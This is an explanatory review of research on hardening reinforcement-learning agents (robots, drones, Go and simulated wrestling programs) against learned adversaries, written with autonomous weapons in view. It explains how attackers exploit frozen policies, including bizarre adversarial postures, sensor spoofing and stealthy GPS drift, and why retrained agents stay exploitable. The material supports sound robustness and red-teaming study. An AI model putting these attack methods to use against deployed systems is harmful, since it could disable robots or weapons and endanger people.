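# Does retraining an agent against learned attackers make it robust? Evidence from robotics, Go and other fields, and what it suggests for autonomous weapons

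## What does it mean to harden an agent against a learned attacker?

Adversarial training aims to make a machine-learning system more reliable by training it on cases that a person or another program has chosen to make it fail. It is a common defence for image classifiers. An agent is a system that acts step by step in pursuit of a goal, such as a robot or a game-playing program, and its hard cases can come from a second learning system. Developers train this attacker to beat the agent, retrain the agent against it, and repeat. They hope each round removes a weakness until none worth exploiting is left. Autonomous weapons are a demanding case because their makers have to harden them before meeting the enemy who will try to defeat them.

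These agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and observes the new state. Over many attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its return, which is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counted slightly less in most versions. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it observes. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

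An agent learning a competitive game also needs an opponent. In self-play, the agent plays copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. KataGo, a freely available Go program far stronger than any human, learned this way. Self-play resembles adversarial training, but *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) points out that it makes an agent robust against itself, not necessarily against other opponents. A copy has the same blind spots as the original, so it may never play the moves that would expose them.

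### The worst opponent

Most of the theory concerns two-player zero-sum games, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. Chess and Go are examples. Write R(π, α) for the average return of an agent with policy π when it faces an opponent with policy α. The opponent's return is then −R(π, α), and the opponent does best by making R as small as it can. An agent that has to be ready for anybody should therefore pick the policy whose worst case is least bad:

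V = max over π of min over α of R(π, α)

This is the minimax objective. The agent maximises its return against the worst opponent, and V, the value of the game, is the highest return it can guarantee. The opponent need not be a player in the usual sense. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) applied this objective to simulated robots, with an opponent that pushes the robot off balance.

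The opponent's strategy that does best against one given, unchanging policy π is the best response to π, written b(π). Exploitability is the gap between what the agent could have guaranteed and what it gets against its best response:

exploitability of π = V − R(π, b(π))

In rock-paper-scissors, with a win scored as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, the value of the game is 0. A player can secure that average by choosing each move at random with equal probability. If a player instead chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 1/4. No other reply does better, so this player's exploitability is 1/4.

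Nobody can compute an exact best response in a large game, because it requires going through the entire tree of possible games. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) calls the calculation barely feasible for a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes, which has about 10^14 decision points, compared with about 10^170 for Go.

Researchers instead learn a best response. They freeze the agent's policy, which turns the game into an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem for the attacker. The frozen agent replies to the attacker's moves according to a fixed rule, so for the attacker those replies are part of how the world behaves, like friction or gravity. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this by including the frozen policy in the equations for how the environment changes from one step to the next. Researchers can then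 use any standard training algorithm to look for a strategy that beats the agent.

The trained attacker a only approximates the best response b(π), so the measured gap V − R(π, a) is a lower bound on the agent's true exploitability. By definition, no opponent holds the agent to a lower return than b(π) does, which means R(π, a) is at least R(π, b(π)). In the rock-paper-scissors example, an attacker that had learned to choose at random between paper and rock would gain 1/8 per game, and an experimenter who stopped there would report half the true exploitability.

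A learned attacker can miss a weakness because its training ended too early, because it settled on a mediocre strategy, or because it never tried the moves that matter. Recent papers routinely acknowledge this. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three attackers by different methods and keeps the most successful, but still treats the result as a lower estimate of how exploitable the agent is. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which tests an agent for the bluffing game liar's poker, also warns that a better exploiter than its learned attackers may exist. A successful attack proves that the agent has a weakness, but how much a failed attack shows depends on how thoroughly the attacker searched.

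Exploitability is also a crude measure of quality. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that resigns every game. Both always lose to a best response, so they are equally exploitable, even though the first is clearly better. They suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs to find a winning strategy. This is arguably more useful to know in a game like Go, where perfect play is out of reach and every program therefore has some weakness to find.

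### One round of attack and retraining

In this literature, the agent under attack is called the victim and the learned attacker is called the adversary. Each round begins by freezing the victim, and the adversary then plays many games against it and earns a reward for winning. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) calls this victim-play, to distinguish it from self-play. The adversary trains only on its own moves because its task is to exploit the victim, not imitate it.

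The adversary can win without becoming a good player, by learning an adversarial policy, a strategy that provokes the victim's errors but would lose to ordinary opponents. Experimenters can therefore distinguish an exploit from greater overall skill. If the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats a third player, and that player beats the adversary, then the adversary is very likely exploiting a specific flaw. Wang and colleagues also track how much training the adversary gets and its thinking time, because a stronger Go program trained for longer would also beat the victim but reveal little about its flaws.

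The developers then freeze the adversary and retrain the victim on games against it, usually mixed with ordinary self-play so that the victim does not forget how to play other opponents. They stop when the victim's win rate against this adversary levels off. That completes one round. In iterated adversarial training, they train another adversary against the hardened victim, retrain the victim again, and repeat for as many rounds as their resources allow.

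After any round, one might want to know whether the victim now beats the attack it trained on, and whether it beats an attacker trained after the defence was in place. People often confuse these two questions.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how far apart the answers can be. The rock-heavy player meets an adversary that always plays paper. Retraining against that adversary alone leads the player to scissors every time, and it now wins every game against the old attack. A fresh adversary needs only to play rock. The player's exploitability has gone from 1/4 to 1, while its record against the attack it trained on is perfect. Real retraining, with its mixture of other games, should rarely go so badly wrong, but nothing in the record against the old adversary would reveal it if it did. Pinto and colleagues gave the same reason for letting their adversary keep learning: an agent that trains against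 an unchanging adversary can overfit to it, which means learning that adversary's habits instead of a general defence. (Strategies that chase each other in circles are one of several explanations for exploits that survive retraining.)

A fixed attack is one that stays the same after the victim has changed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed "after a defense has been completely specified", with knowledge of that defence. The paper concerns image classifiers, but its definition also applies to agents, as does its comparison of a final adaptive attack to the test data that developers hold back during training. Once the developers retrain the victim again, the adaptive attack becomes a fixed one, and they need a new adaptive attack.

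In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue for adaptive testing. They write that withstanding non-adaptive attacks is "necessary but not sufficient", and they consider an evaluation that stops there to be of very limited use. They call robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack works, while the attacker has to find only one that does. Random testing can easily miss a rare failure that an opponent could find by searching for it. If a system fails once in a billion situations, a test on a million random ones has less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

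The weaker kind of test nonetheless remains common. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), on protecting Google's language model from instructions hidden in the text it reads, notes that many academic evaluations rely on attacks that do not adapt. Among game-playing agents, Czempin and Gleave point to work by Guo and colleagues (2021), who retrained victims against stronger adversaries but never trained an attacker against the hardened victims. Their experiment therefore tests only whether the victims resist the old attack.

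### What the attacker can see

Any claim of robustness depends on the threat model, meaning the assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do. An attacker with white-box access can read everything, including the network's weights, while one with black-box access sees only some of the network's outputs. The Go experiments assume gray-box access, in which the attacker can feed the victim's network any position and see the output but cannot read the weights.

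Gray-box access helps a Go-playing adversary considerably. Go programs choose a move by searching through possible continuations, and an ordinary program has to guess what its opponent would do at each step. An adversary with gray-box access can query the victim's own network instead. Wang and colleagues note that an attacker has this access whenever it can run a copy of the system, for example because the system is on sale or open source. A military that captured a working enemy drone might have similar access.

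Gray-box access is most valuable when the policy stays the same, as it often does in deployed systems. Gleave and colleagues observe that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it so that later training cannot introduce new faults. This is sensible for safety, but it also lets an attacker train against the same policy for as long as it likes.

Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on keeping the system secret, following a long-standing principle in cryptography that a design should remain secure when the enemy knows how it works. A defender may keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. The weights of a large network are poorly suited to being such a secret, since replacing them means training again. Extra knowledge can only help an attacker, so if a gray-box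 attack succeeds in an experiment, a white-box attacker could do at least as well. However, a system that withstands gray-box attacks may still fall to somebody who has the weights.

### Three ways to define robustness

Ideally, a robust agent would be minimally exploitable, but nobody can measure that in a game as large as Go. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses three working definitions.

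**Human robustness** means that the system makes no disastrous mistake that a person would have avoided. A satnav that directs a car down a boat ramp lacks it, even if the satnav is better than any passenger at finding routes across a city, because any passenger would have told the driver to stop. The formal definition involves a hypothetical observer who can foresee how everything will turn out and may hand individual decisions to a human of ordinary skill. If the human, without the benefit of hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do substantially better, the system is not human-robust. The human does not have to be the better player overall, because the observer chooses which decisions to hand over. "Consistently" and "intentionally" exclude lucky guesses. The definition applies only relative to a stated set of opponents, since one could always invent an opponent that resigns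 whenever a human makes a move.

Tseng and colleagues define **training-compute robustness** as the least computation needed to train an adversary that wins a chosen share of games while using no more computation per move than the victim. An agent that can be beaten may still be well defended if training such an adversary takes more resources than winning is worth. They often express the measure as a fraction of the computation used to train the victim. For an adversary that wins half its games, the fraction can't exceed one, because an attacker could repeat the victim's training and draw even with it on average. An attacker with the victim's weights could copy them and do no training at all. As with exploitability, experiments can bound the true figure from one side only. Each successful attack shows that the minimum is no higher than the computation that attack used, and a later attack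 may need less.

**Inference-compute robustness**, which Tseng and colleagues present as the more speculative of their definitions, is a system's ability to correct its mistakes when it has more time to compute. Rechecking a restaurant bill will probably catch a slip in the addition, but it won't catch a price that was misremembered. For a Go program, computing time is measured in visits, the number of positions it examines by search before each move. Its robustness is how quickly its win rate against an adversary rises as its visits increase, taking the slowest rise among all the adversaries considered. This can be compared with how quickly extra visits help the program against a copy of itself with a fixed number of visits. If they help much less against the adversary, the search is probably relying on the same mistaken judgement that caused the original error.

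A system can do well by one of these definitions and badly by another. An exploit might take enormous effort to discover but almost none to reuse, and the blunder it causes might be one that any beginner would avoid. A program might recover from every trap when it has a minute per move, but that is of little use if it has to act within a second.

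## Does training against a learned disturbance make robots more robust?

Most robots that use reinforcement learning train in simulation, because trial and error on real hardware is slow, costly and sometimes dangerous. But no simulator matches the world exactly, so a robot that walks well on a simulated floor may slip on a real one. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) treats this "reality gap" as one of the main threats to the robustness of learned agents. Pinto and colleagues proposed robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) to address it. In RARL, an adversary learns how best to push the robot over while the robot learns its task.

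### Modelling error as an opponent

Engineers can prepare a robot for conditions that differ from the simulation by training it on many combinations of properties such as its weight and the friction of the floor, but Pinto and colleagues object that nobody can list every difference. They borrow their alternative from H-infinity control, a branch of control engineering in which the designer treats nature as an opponent in a zero-sum game. The designer assumes the most damaging disturbance and looks for the controller that keeps the damage smallest relative to the size of the disturbance.

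Errors in the model count as disturbances too. If the real floor is stickier than the simulated one, the robot's foot moves as though something were pulling it backwards where it touches the floor. A robot that can cope with any such pull should also cope with the sticky floor, even if its simulator never included one. Engineers often cannot solve the H-infinity game with equations for a machine as complicated as a walking robot. Morimoto and Doya turned the game into a reinforcement-learning problem in 2005, and Pinto and colleagues later extended their approach to neural networks.

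What should such a robot maximise? Let ρ be its return in one possible version of the world, with its own friction, masses and so on. A high average of ρ can hide a few disastrous versions. Pinto and colleagues therefore aim at a quantity called conditional value at risk:

ρ_RC = E[ρ | ρ ≤ Q_α(ρ)]

Here E means the average, and Q_α(ρ) is the level below which a fraction α of the returns fall. With a hundred equally likely versions of the world and α = 0.1, ρ_RC is the average return in the ten worst. Random sampling would mostly simulate the other ninety. An adversary that gains whatever the robot loses seeks out the bad cases, so the algorithm never has to calculate the quantile.

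The limit on the adversary's force then plays the same role as α. At zero force, RARL is ordinary reinforcement learning. As the limit rises, the robot trains on worse cases. If the limit is too high, the adversary can make every attempt fail, which leaves the robot nothing to learn from. Whoever sets the limit needs a rough idea of what the robot will face after deployment.

The designer also chooses where the adversary may push. In simulation, the adversary can act in ways the robot's body cannot, such as changing the friction of the floor while the robot is mid-stride. Pinto and colleagues see this as an advantage, because an engineer who knows where a robot is weak can aim the adversary there.

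### The alternating algorithm

At every time step the robot and the adversary observe the same state and act simultaneously. The robot receives a reward r and the adversary receives −r. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Give both neural networks random weights.
2. Freeze the adversary. Run the simulation with the adversary pushing, and adjust the robot's weights to raise its return. Repeat this a set number of times.
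3. Freeze the robot. Run the simulation again, and adjust the adversary's weights to lower the robot's return. Repeat this a set number of times.
4. Go back to step 2, and continue until training converges or the planned number of rounds is over.

The RARL adversary keeps its weights from one round to the next instead of being trained from scratch each time. It gets only a few updates before the robot's policy changes again, so it is not guaranteed to ever come close to a best response to the current robot.

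The adversary learns sensible tricks. In one task, the robot is a cart that has to balance a pole. When the cart is standing still and the pole leans, the adversary pushes the pole further over. When the cart is moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushes in the direction of travel, so the cart has to go even faster to stay under the pole and may run out of track. A push the other way would be easier to counter, since the cart could slow down.

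### What the original experiments found

Pinto and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks. The adversary pushed the middle of the pole on the cart, the torso and both feet of a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, the centre of a three-link Swimmer, the foot of a one-legged Hopper, and both feet of a two-legged Walker2d. Results in reinforcement learning depend heavily on the random starting weights, so the team trained 50 policies per task. The baseline used the same learning algorithm with no adversary.

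They first compared the policies without any disturbance. The best RARL policy scored 5444 on HalfCheetah against 5093 for the best baseline policy, and 5854 against 5418 on Walker2d, gains of 7% and 8%. There was no gain on Swimmer (354 against 358) or Hopper (3590 against 3614), and both methods got the maximum of 1000 on the pole. Averaged over all 50 policies of each kind, RARL did better on each of the four harder tasks, and on Hopper its results also varied much less from run to run. Part of the benefit therefore seems to be that fewer training runs go wrong, which is useful but isn't robustness to an attack.

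The policies had trained with standard masses and friction. The experimenters then tested them with heavier and lighter bodies and on more and less slippery floors. The baseline's return dropped sharply when the friction changed, while RARL's dropped less. When they varied mass and friction together for Hopper and HalfCheetah, RARL scored higher in most combinations. This is probably the best evidence in the study, because the adversary had only applied forces and had never altered mass or friction. The result is what we would expect if modelling errors affect a robot the way pushes do.

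In the last test, an adaptive attack, Pinto and colleagues froze each finished policy and trained a new adversary against it. The RARL policies again did better than the baseline.

However, the experiment tested only a narrow kind of robustness. Pinto and colleagues attribute the result to the fact that RARL "was trained on similar adversaries". They defined one small set of force points for each task, and the new adversary pushed the robot in much the same way as the one it had trained against. They didn't test whether a Hopper trained with pushes to its foot could handle pushes to its torso. The baseline trained without any pushes, so the comparison can't show whether the benefit came from using a learned adversary or just from training with pushes. A third group trained with random pushes would have helped separate the two. All the tests also took place in simulation, although the method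 was meant to help robots work outside it.

None of this means RARL failed at its intended purpose. A delivery robot may only need to resist a moderate range of forces, because nobody is choosing floors to trip it. But an enemy can choose a disturbance outside that range, which makes the choice of range the weak point.

### When the two learners do not settle down

A second problem with the alternating algorithm is that it may never settle on the game's solution. Suppose the robot controls a number x, the adversary controls a number y, and the robot's return is xy. The solution of this game is x = y = 0. The two sides take turns adjusting their own numbers in the direction that helps them, so the robot adds 0.1y to x, then the adversary subtracts 0.1x from y. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0, the pair circles the solution indefinitely. If both sides move at the same time instead, x² + y² grows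 by 1% with every step, and the pair spirals away from the solution.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work that found such instability even in linear-quadratic systems, which are among the simplest problems in control theory. Huang and colleagues attribute the instability partly to each learner's surroundings changing as the other learns. They also think a zero-sum game is the wrong setup, because it rewards the adversary for making the task impossible.

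This happened in one of their experiments. A simulated car has to merge onto a motorway, and the adversary controls how aggressively another car drives. After about 20 rounds of training, the zero-sum adversary learned to block the main lane before the merging car arrived. From then on the merging car could not succeed whatever it did, and it learned only to drive to the end of the ramp and crash.

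Their repair changes what the adversary wants. They add a third learner, an "oracle" that trains to do as well as possible in whatever conditions the adversary creates. If R is the robot's return and V* is the oracle's, the adversary maximises

α(−R) + (1 − α)V*

This α is unrelated to the earlier one. With α = 1, the adversary is rewarded only for making the robot fail, as in RARL. With α = 0.5, it is rewarded for the gap between what the robot achieves and what the oracle achieves. An impossible task then gives it no reward, since the oracle fails as well. As the robot improves, the adversary has to find harder conditions that are still solvable.

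Huang and colleagues also change how the robot learns. They treat the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. This fits deployment, where a robot's policy is fixed first and the world tests it afterwards. If θ stands for the robot's weights and ψ for the adversary's, the robot adjusts its weights according to

dR/dθ = ∂R/∂θ + (dψ/dθ)(∂R/∂ψ)

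The first term is the direct effect of changing the robot's weights. The second is the indirect effect of the adversary's response to that change, and ordinary RARL omits it. But the method requires second derivatives, and a network with 10,000 weights has 100 million of them.

On the motorway, the merging car learned to cross the middle lane quickly, and it coped with a wide range of aggressiveness in the other driver. In a moon-landing game where the craft's commands arrive late, the method worked best with α at 0.4 or 0.5. Higher values made the pilot too cautious, and α = 0 left it fragile. The new learning rule also made training steadier than simple alternation did. But both tasks were small, with five training runs per result, and the tests used preset levels of aggressiveness and delay. Huang and colleagues did not report training a new adversary against the finished policies. Their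 experiments therefore support the claim that the method makes training steadier and sets a better level of difficulty, but they don't show whether the policies would withstand a new attacker.

Other researchers have avoided the alternation altogether. Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, worked on software agents that run a simulated electricity grid, with an adversary that disconnects power lines. Their learned adversaries cut the performance of several competition-winning agents by more than 90%. When they came to build a defence, they cited evidence that alternating training converges slowly and "does not confer greater robustness", and they retrained the agent against a single frozen adversary instead. They report large improvements both with and without an attack. It is a practical choice,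 but it brings back the danger of overfitting to one opponent. (Training against many adversaries at once is another way out.)

### Disturbing what the robot senses

A hostile party that cannot push a robot may still be able to feed it false readings. This kind of attack changes what the robot observes but not the world itself. The attacker can alter each reading by at most ε, called its budget.

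Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, adapted alternating training to this case and called the result ATLA. Their first example has no neural network. An agent crosses a small grid to reach a target while avoiding traps, and it knows the best move from every square. The adversary can make it believe that it is one square away from its true position, which is enough to lead the agent into a trap repeatedly. The flaw is in the policy, which looks only at the current reading and so cannot detect that the reading is false. A policy with only eight internal states of memory almost completely defeats the same adversary, presumably because a series of false readings is harder to keep consistent than a single one.

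ATLA therefore combines alternating training with a network that remembers past observations. Zhang and colleagues also tried adding a smoothing penalty, which discourages the policy from changing its action much when the observation changes slightly. Their testing was unusually thorough. For each method, they trained 21 agents and reported results for the one with median robustness. They attacked each agent in six different ways, including with adversaries trained by reinforcement learning against the frozen policy, and used the worst result from hundreds of attackers. Each table cell gives the average return without an attack, then under the worst attack. Ant is a four-legged robot.

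| Task | Ordinary training | Alternating training | Alternating, with memory | Alternating, with memory and smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3167 / 636 | 2559 / 976 | 3487 / 1224 | 3291 / 1772 |
| Walker2d | 4472 / 1086 | 3138 / 2213 | 3920 / 3219 | 3842 / 3239 |
| Ant | 5687 / −872 | 4894 / 33 | 5612 / 716 | 5359 / 3765 |
| HalfCheetah | 7117 / −660 | 5417 / 2170 | 5766 / 2485 | 6157 / 4806 |

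Alternating training helps on every task, including against attackers developed after the defence, which is better evidence than Pinto and colleagues had. But on Ant, alternation alone only gets the robot from running backwards to roughly standing still. Training with the smoothing penalty and no adversary reached 2511 there, so the penalty probably accounts for most of the final figure. Alternation alone also reduced the return without an attack by 14% to 30%, though adding memory recovered some of that.

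The strength of the training adversary also matters, and retraining against a weak one can evidently be worse than not retraining at all. Zhang and colleagues tested an older form of adversarial training that uses a weaker attack. On Hopper, it left the robot with a return of 291 under the worst attack, less than half the undefended robot's return.

The hundreds of attackers in these tests all kept to one budget and one way of interfering. *ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when the interference changes. It compares a new controller for a small simulated drone under sensor attack with a RARL policy trained on corrupted sensor readings instead of pushes. When the attacks hit sensors that had also been attacked in training, RARL completed 83% of its missions on average across five types of sensor and never crashed. Against stealthy attacks, which gradually build up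 a small error in the drone's satellite-navigation position, it completed 63% and crashed in 18%.

They then trained RARL on attacks against one sensor and tested it on attacks against another. After training on false satellite positions only, it completed none of its missions under attacks on the gyroscope, which measures the drone's orientation, and crashed in 60% of them. After training on gyroscope attacks only, it completed 5% of its missions under false satellite positions and crashed in 70%. The policy had learned to rely less on one sensor, which seems not to have helped when the attack moved to the other.

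ARMOR, the controller that Dash and colleagues propose, completed 60% and 70% of its missions in the same two tests. During training, one network receives the sensor readings, along with which sensor is under attack and how large the attack is, and condenses this into a short summary for the policy. A second network then learns to produce the same summary from the last 200 sensor readings alone, so the drone can fly without any separate information about the attack.

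The comparison is limited because ARMOR's developers ran the rival RARL baseline themselves, on one drone model in one simulator. Every attack followed a preset pattern of drift, oscillation or random error, and nobody trained an attacker against ARMOR. Its lead over RARL therefore shows that it carries over better to unfamiliar faults, but is little evidence of how it would fare against an opponent who studied it.

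### Random noise is a poor stand-in for an attacker

In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did train a new attacker for each defended policy. They attacked "safe" controllers, which learn to earn reward while keeping violations of a safety rule, such as a speed limit or a boundary, below a set level. The attacker had no access to the controller's network and could not query it. It learned from 20 recorded episodes of safe driving or flying and from practice in a copy of the task.

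The table shows the average number of violations in episodes of at most 300 steps, with the observation budget at 0.10. The first two defended policies were trained against attacks designed to raise the controller's reward or its violations. The last row shows the result for the most successful of three smoothing penalties, which are similar to the one Zhang and colleagues used.

| Training of the victim | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
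|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Against reward-raising attacks | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Against violation-raising attacks | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| With random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Best smoothing penalty | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |

On CarCircle, the three policies that had trained on attacks or noise committed between 0.1 and 15 violations when the experimenters added random noise to the policies' observations, compared with 48 for the undefended policy. Under the learned attack, the same three policies committed 65 or more, so a developer who tested only with noise would have wrongly concluded that the defence worked.

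On DroneRun, all three defended policies did worse than the undefended one. That comparison probably exaggerates the harm, because the learned attack happened to work badly on the undefended drone. In a separate test, random noise of the same size caused the undefended drone about 129 violations. But two of the three defended policies exceeded even that figure. Fan and colleagues tested only one trained policy for each combination of task and defence, so another training run might have turned out differently.

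The smoothing penalties protected the controllers but reduced their return. On DroneRun the return without an attack was 553, compared with 1137 for the undefended policy, and one of the three variants had such a low return that Fan and colleagues left it out. In a fourth task, CarRun, they tested policies from a different safe-training algorithm called FOCOPS. These cars drive more slowly, and the extra margin appears to protect them with a smaller loss of return, which was 721 to 794 without an attack instead of 853. They committed no violations at attack budgets up to 0.10. At 0.20 the disturbance exceeded that margin, and they committed between 29 and 68 violations, against 257 for the undefended car.

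Two differences may explain why training against attacks helped in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues but did so little in the 2026 study, though neither explanation has been tested directly. First, Zhang and colleagues used an adversary that learned alongside the robot and kept improving, whereas the defended controllers in the 2026 study had trained against attacks calculated from the controller's own estimates of future reward and violations. Zhang and colleagues had already found one defence of roughly this type to be weak. Second, the two studies measure different things, and a controller can keep most of its return while becoming much less safe. In a simulated driving task, the strongest attack that Fan and colleagues report raised a controller's violations from almost none to about 12 per episode but lowered its return only from 256.5 to 246.7.

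The starkest figures on the drawbacks of a defence come from a study of surgical robots. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on policies that control a real robot arm from a camera image, working on artificial tissue. The policies had learned by imitating a human operator, not by reinforcement learning, and the attacker could read their weights. The study tried adversarial training on one policy, whose task was to pick up a piece of foam and drop it in a container. The training used three attacks, which were one fixed change applied to every image, a change computed separately for each image, and a change that imitates different lighting.

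Without any attack, the policy's success rate fell from 90% to 30%, mostly because its grasp had become imprecise. Jin and colleagues had picked the mildest of the three training strengths they tried. Smoothing may be the cause here too, since a policy that learns to ignore small differences in an image may also ignore those that show where the foam is. Each figure comes from only ten trials, but a drop from nine successes to three is unlikely to be due to chance.

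The defended policy failed every trial under the lighting attack, although it had trained on attacks of that type. It succeeded in 30% of trials under the fixed alteration, compared with 60% for the undefended policy. The training helped only against the alteration computed for each image, raising the success rate from zero to 20%.

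## What changes when the attacker is another player?

The attackers in the robot experiments had powers that real opponents seldom have, such as pushing a chosen joint or rewriting a sensor reading. In a game, the attacker is a second agent with its own body, and it can change what the victim observes only by moving. Gleave and colleagues compare this to traffic, where other drivers can affect the images from a self-driving car's camera but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. This restriction ought to make the victim safer, but the changes no longer have to be small, since the attacker can do whatever its body and the rules allow.

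### Winning by falling over

Gleave and colleagues attacked policies that an OpenAI team had trained for contests between two simulated robots. The policies had learned by self-play, against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents, for between 680 and 1,360 million timesteps. Each adversary trained against one frozen victim for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% of the victim's own training. Training an adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores. The adversary could play any number of games against the victim but had no access to the victim's weights.

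Three of the games used humanoid bodies. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker and cross a finish line. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout between a kicker and a goalie. In Sumo Humans, two wrestlers in a round arena each try to be the last one standing. The table shows how often one victim in each game lost to a normal self-play opponent and how often it lost to the adversary.

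| Game | Victim | Normal opponent wins | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | Runner | 48% | 86% |
| Kick and Defend | Kicker | 80% | 93% |
| Sumo Humans | Wrestler | 71% | 63% |

The adversarial blocker never stood up. It collapsed into a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversarial goalie wriggled on the ground and made no attempt to stop the ball, yet the kicker often failed to kick it. In sumo, a wrestler who falls loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the arena. One of its three opponents fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The adversary beat the other two less often than normal opponents did.

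The sumo result also depends on a change to the rules. The victims trained under rules that gave a draw to a wrestler who fell before the opponent touched it, so they had less reason to learn to stay upright without contact. Gleave and colleagues counted such a fall as a loss, which makes this the least convincing of the three attacks.

Gleave and colleagues also tried an opponent that moved at random and one that went limp. Both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and sumo, so strange behaviour alone was not enough in those games. The adversary had evidently found particular postures that made the victim fail. In Kick and Defend, the random and limp opponents won up to half the games in some cases, presumably because a kicker can miss without any help.

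The best evidence for this comes from a test in which the victim could not see its opponent. The experimenters left the victim's weights unchanged but replaced its observation of the opponent's joints with a fixed value typical of the start of a game. In You Shall Not Pass, this blindfolded runner beat the adversary in 99% of games, compared with 14% for the runner that could see. If the adversary had been physically blocking the way, the blindfold would not have helped. Against the normal blocker, the blindfolded runner did worse, as one would expect, losing 78% of games instead of 48%.

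These results form a loop like rock-paper-scissors. The blindfolded runner beats the adversary, the adversary beats the ordinary runner, the ordinary runner narrowly beats the normal blocker, and the normal blocker beats the blindfolded runner. Gleave and colleagues found this surprising because the real sports mostly lack such loops, and a professional footballer or sumo wrestler reliably beats an amateur. In a game with such loops, a policy's record against ordinary opponents is a poor guide to how it will do against an unusual one.

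The researchers also recorded the activity inside the victims' networks. This activity differed most from normal play when victims faced adversaries, but it was almost as unusual against the random opponent, which hardly ever won outside Kick and Defend. An alarm triggered by unusual activity, an idea they mention for future work, might therefore have trouble telling a dangerous opponent from a clumsy one.

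### When does this kind of attack work?

The amount of the victim's input that the attacker controls seems to matter. In a version of sumo with four-legged robots, the opponent's joint positions make up 15 of the numbers the victim observes, compared with 24 for humanoids, and the adversary won much less often than in the humanoid version. But four-legged robots are also harder to knock over, as Gleave acknowledged in a podcast interview with Filan (2020). Czempin and Gleave later found clearer evidence in a much simpler game called Simple Push. The attack failed in the original game but succeeded once they added a channel through which the players could send each other any of 50 signals. The signals had no direct effect on how anything moved.

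The rules of the game probably matter too, since the strongest results come from attackers that can win just by making the other side malfunction. A goalie wins if the kicker does nothing, and a blocker wins if the runner never arrives. An adversarial kicker would have to make the goalie fail and then get up and score. Gleave told Filan that early experiments had gone somewhat better with the goalie as the attacker, and that the team had not tried the kicker again after improving its method.

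Gleave said that if somebody could wipe his memory after every game of chess and keep playing him, they would probably find a move that reliably made him do something stupid. A frozen policy is always in that position because it does not learn between games. He wanted victims that could learn from being exploited, but they would have to learn very quickly, and reinforcement learning normally takes a huge number of games.

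He expected programs that search ahead to be much harder to fool, because the attacker's trick would have to survive the program's look at the consequences of its blunder. (Researchers later tested this on Go.)

### Retraining the runner

Gleave and colleagues then tried to repair the runner in You Shall Not Pass by continuing to train the original policy in two ways. An "adversary-only" runner played every game against the adversary that had beaten the original. A "mixed" runner faced either that adversary or the normal blocker, chosen at random at the start of each game. *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) reports that the mixed retraining lasted 20 million timesteps, as long as the adversary's own training.

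Both repairs worked against the old adversary, whose win rate fell from 86% to around 10%. But the adversary-only runner lost its ability to play against the normal blocker, a common problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The mixed runner kept most of its ability, though the normal blocker now beat it in 57% of games, up from 48%. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original runner may have relied on cues that were useful against normal blockers but easy for an adversary to manipulate. If so, the retrained runners did worse against the normal blocker partly because they stopped using those cues.

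They then trained a new adversary against each repaired runner. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had against the original runner, so by this measure the repair gave no protection against an attacker who could train again. In the example in Gleave and colleagues' slides, the new adversary beat the repaired runner in 88% of games.

The result can also be read more hopefully, because the new adversaries won differently, by lying on the ground where the runner would trip over them. Gleave takes this as a sign that the hardened policies are "meaningfully more robust", while allowing that they may have other flaws nobody has found. On this view, the runner had learned to ignore its opponent's odd postures, so the attacker had to physically get in its way, which is at least closer to what a blocker is supposed to do.

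That may be right, but the experiment does not show it. Reinforcement learning settles on a strategy that wins, so once an adversary has learned to trip the runner, further training is unlikely to lead it to a posture that works without contact. A more direct test would be to penalise the new adversary for touching the runner and see whether it could still win.

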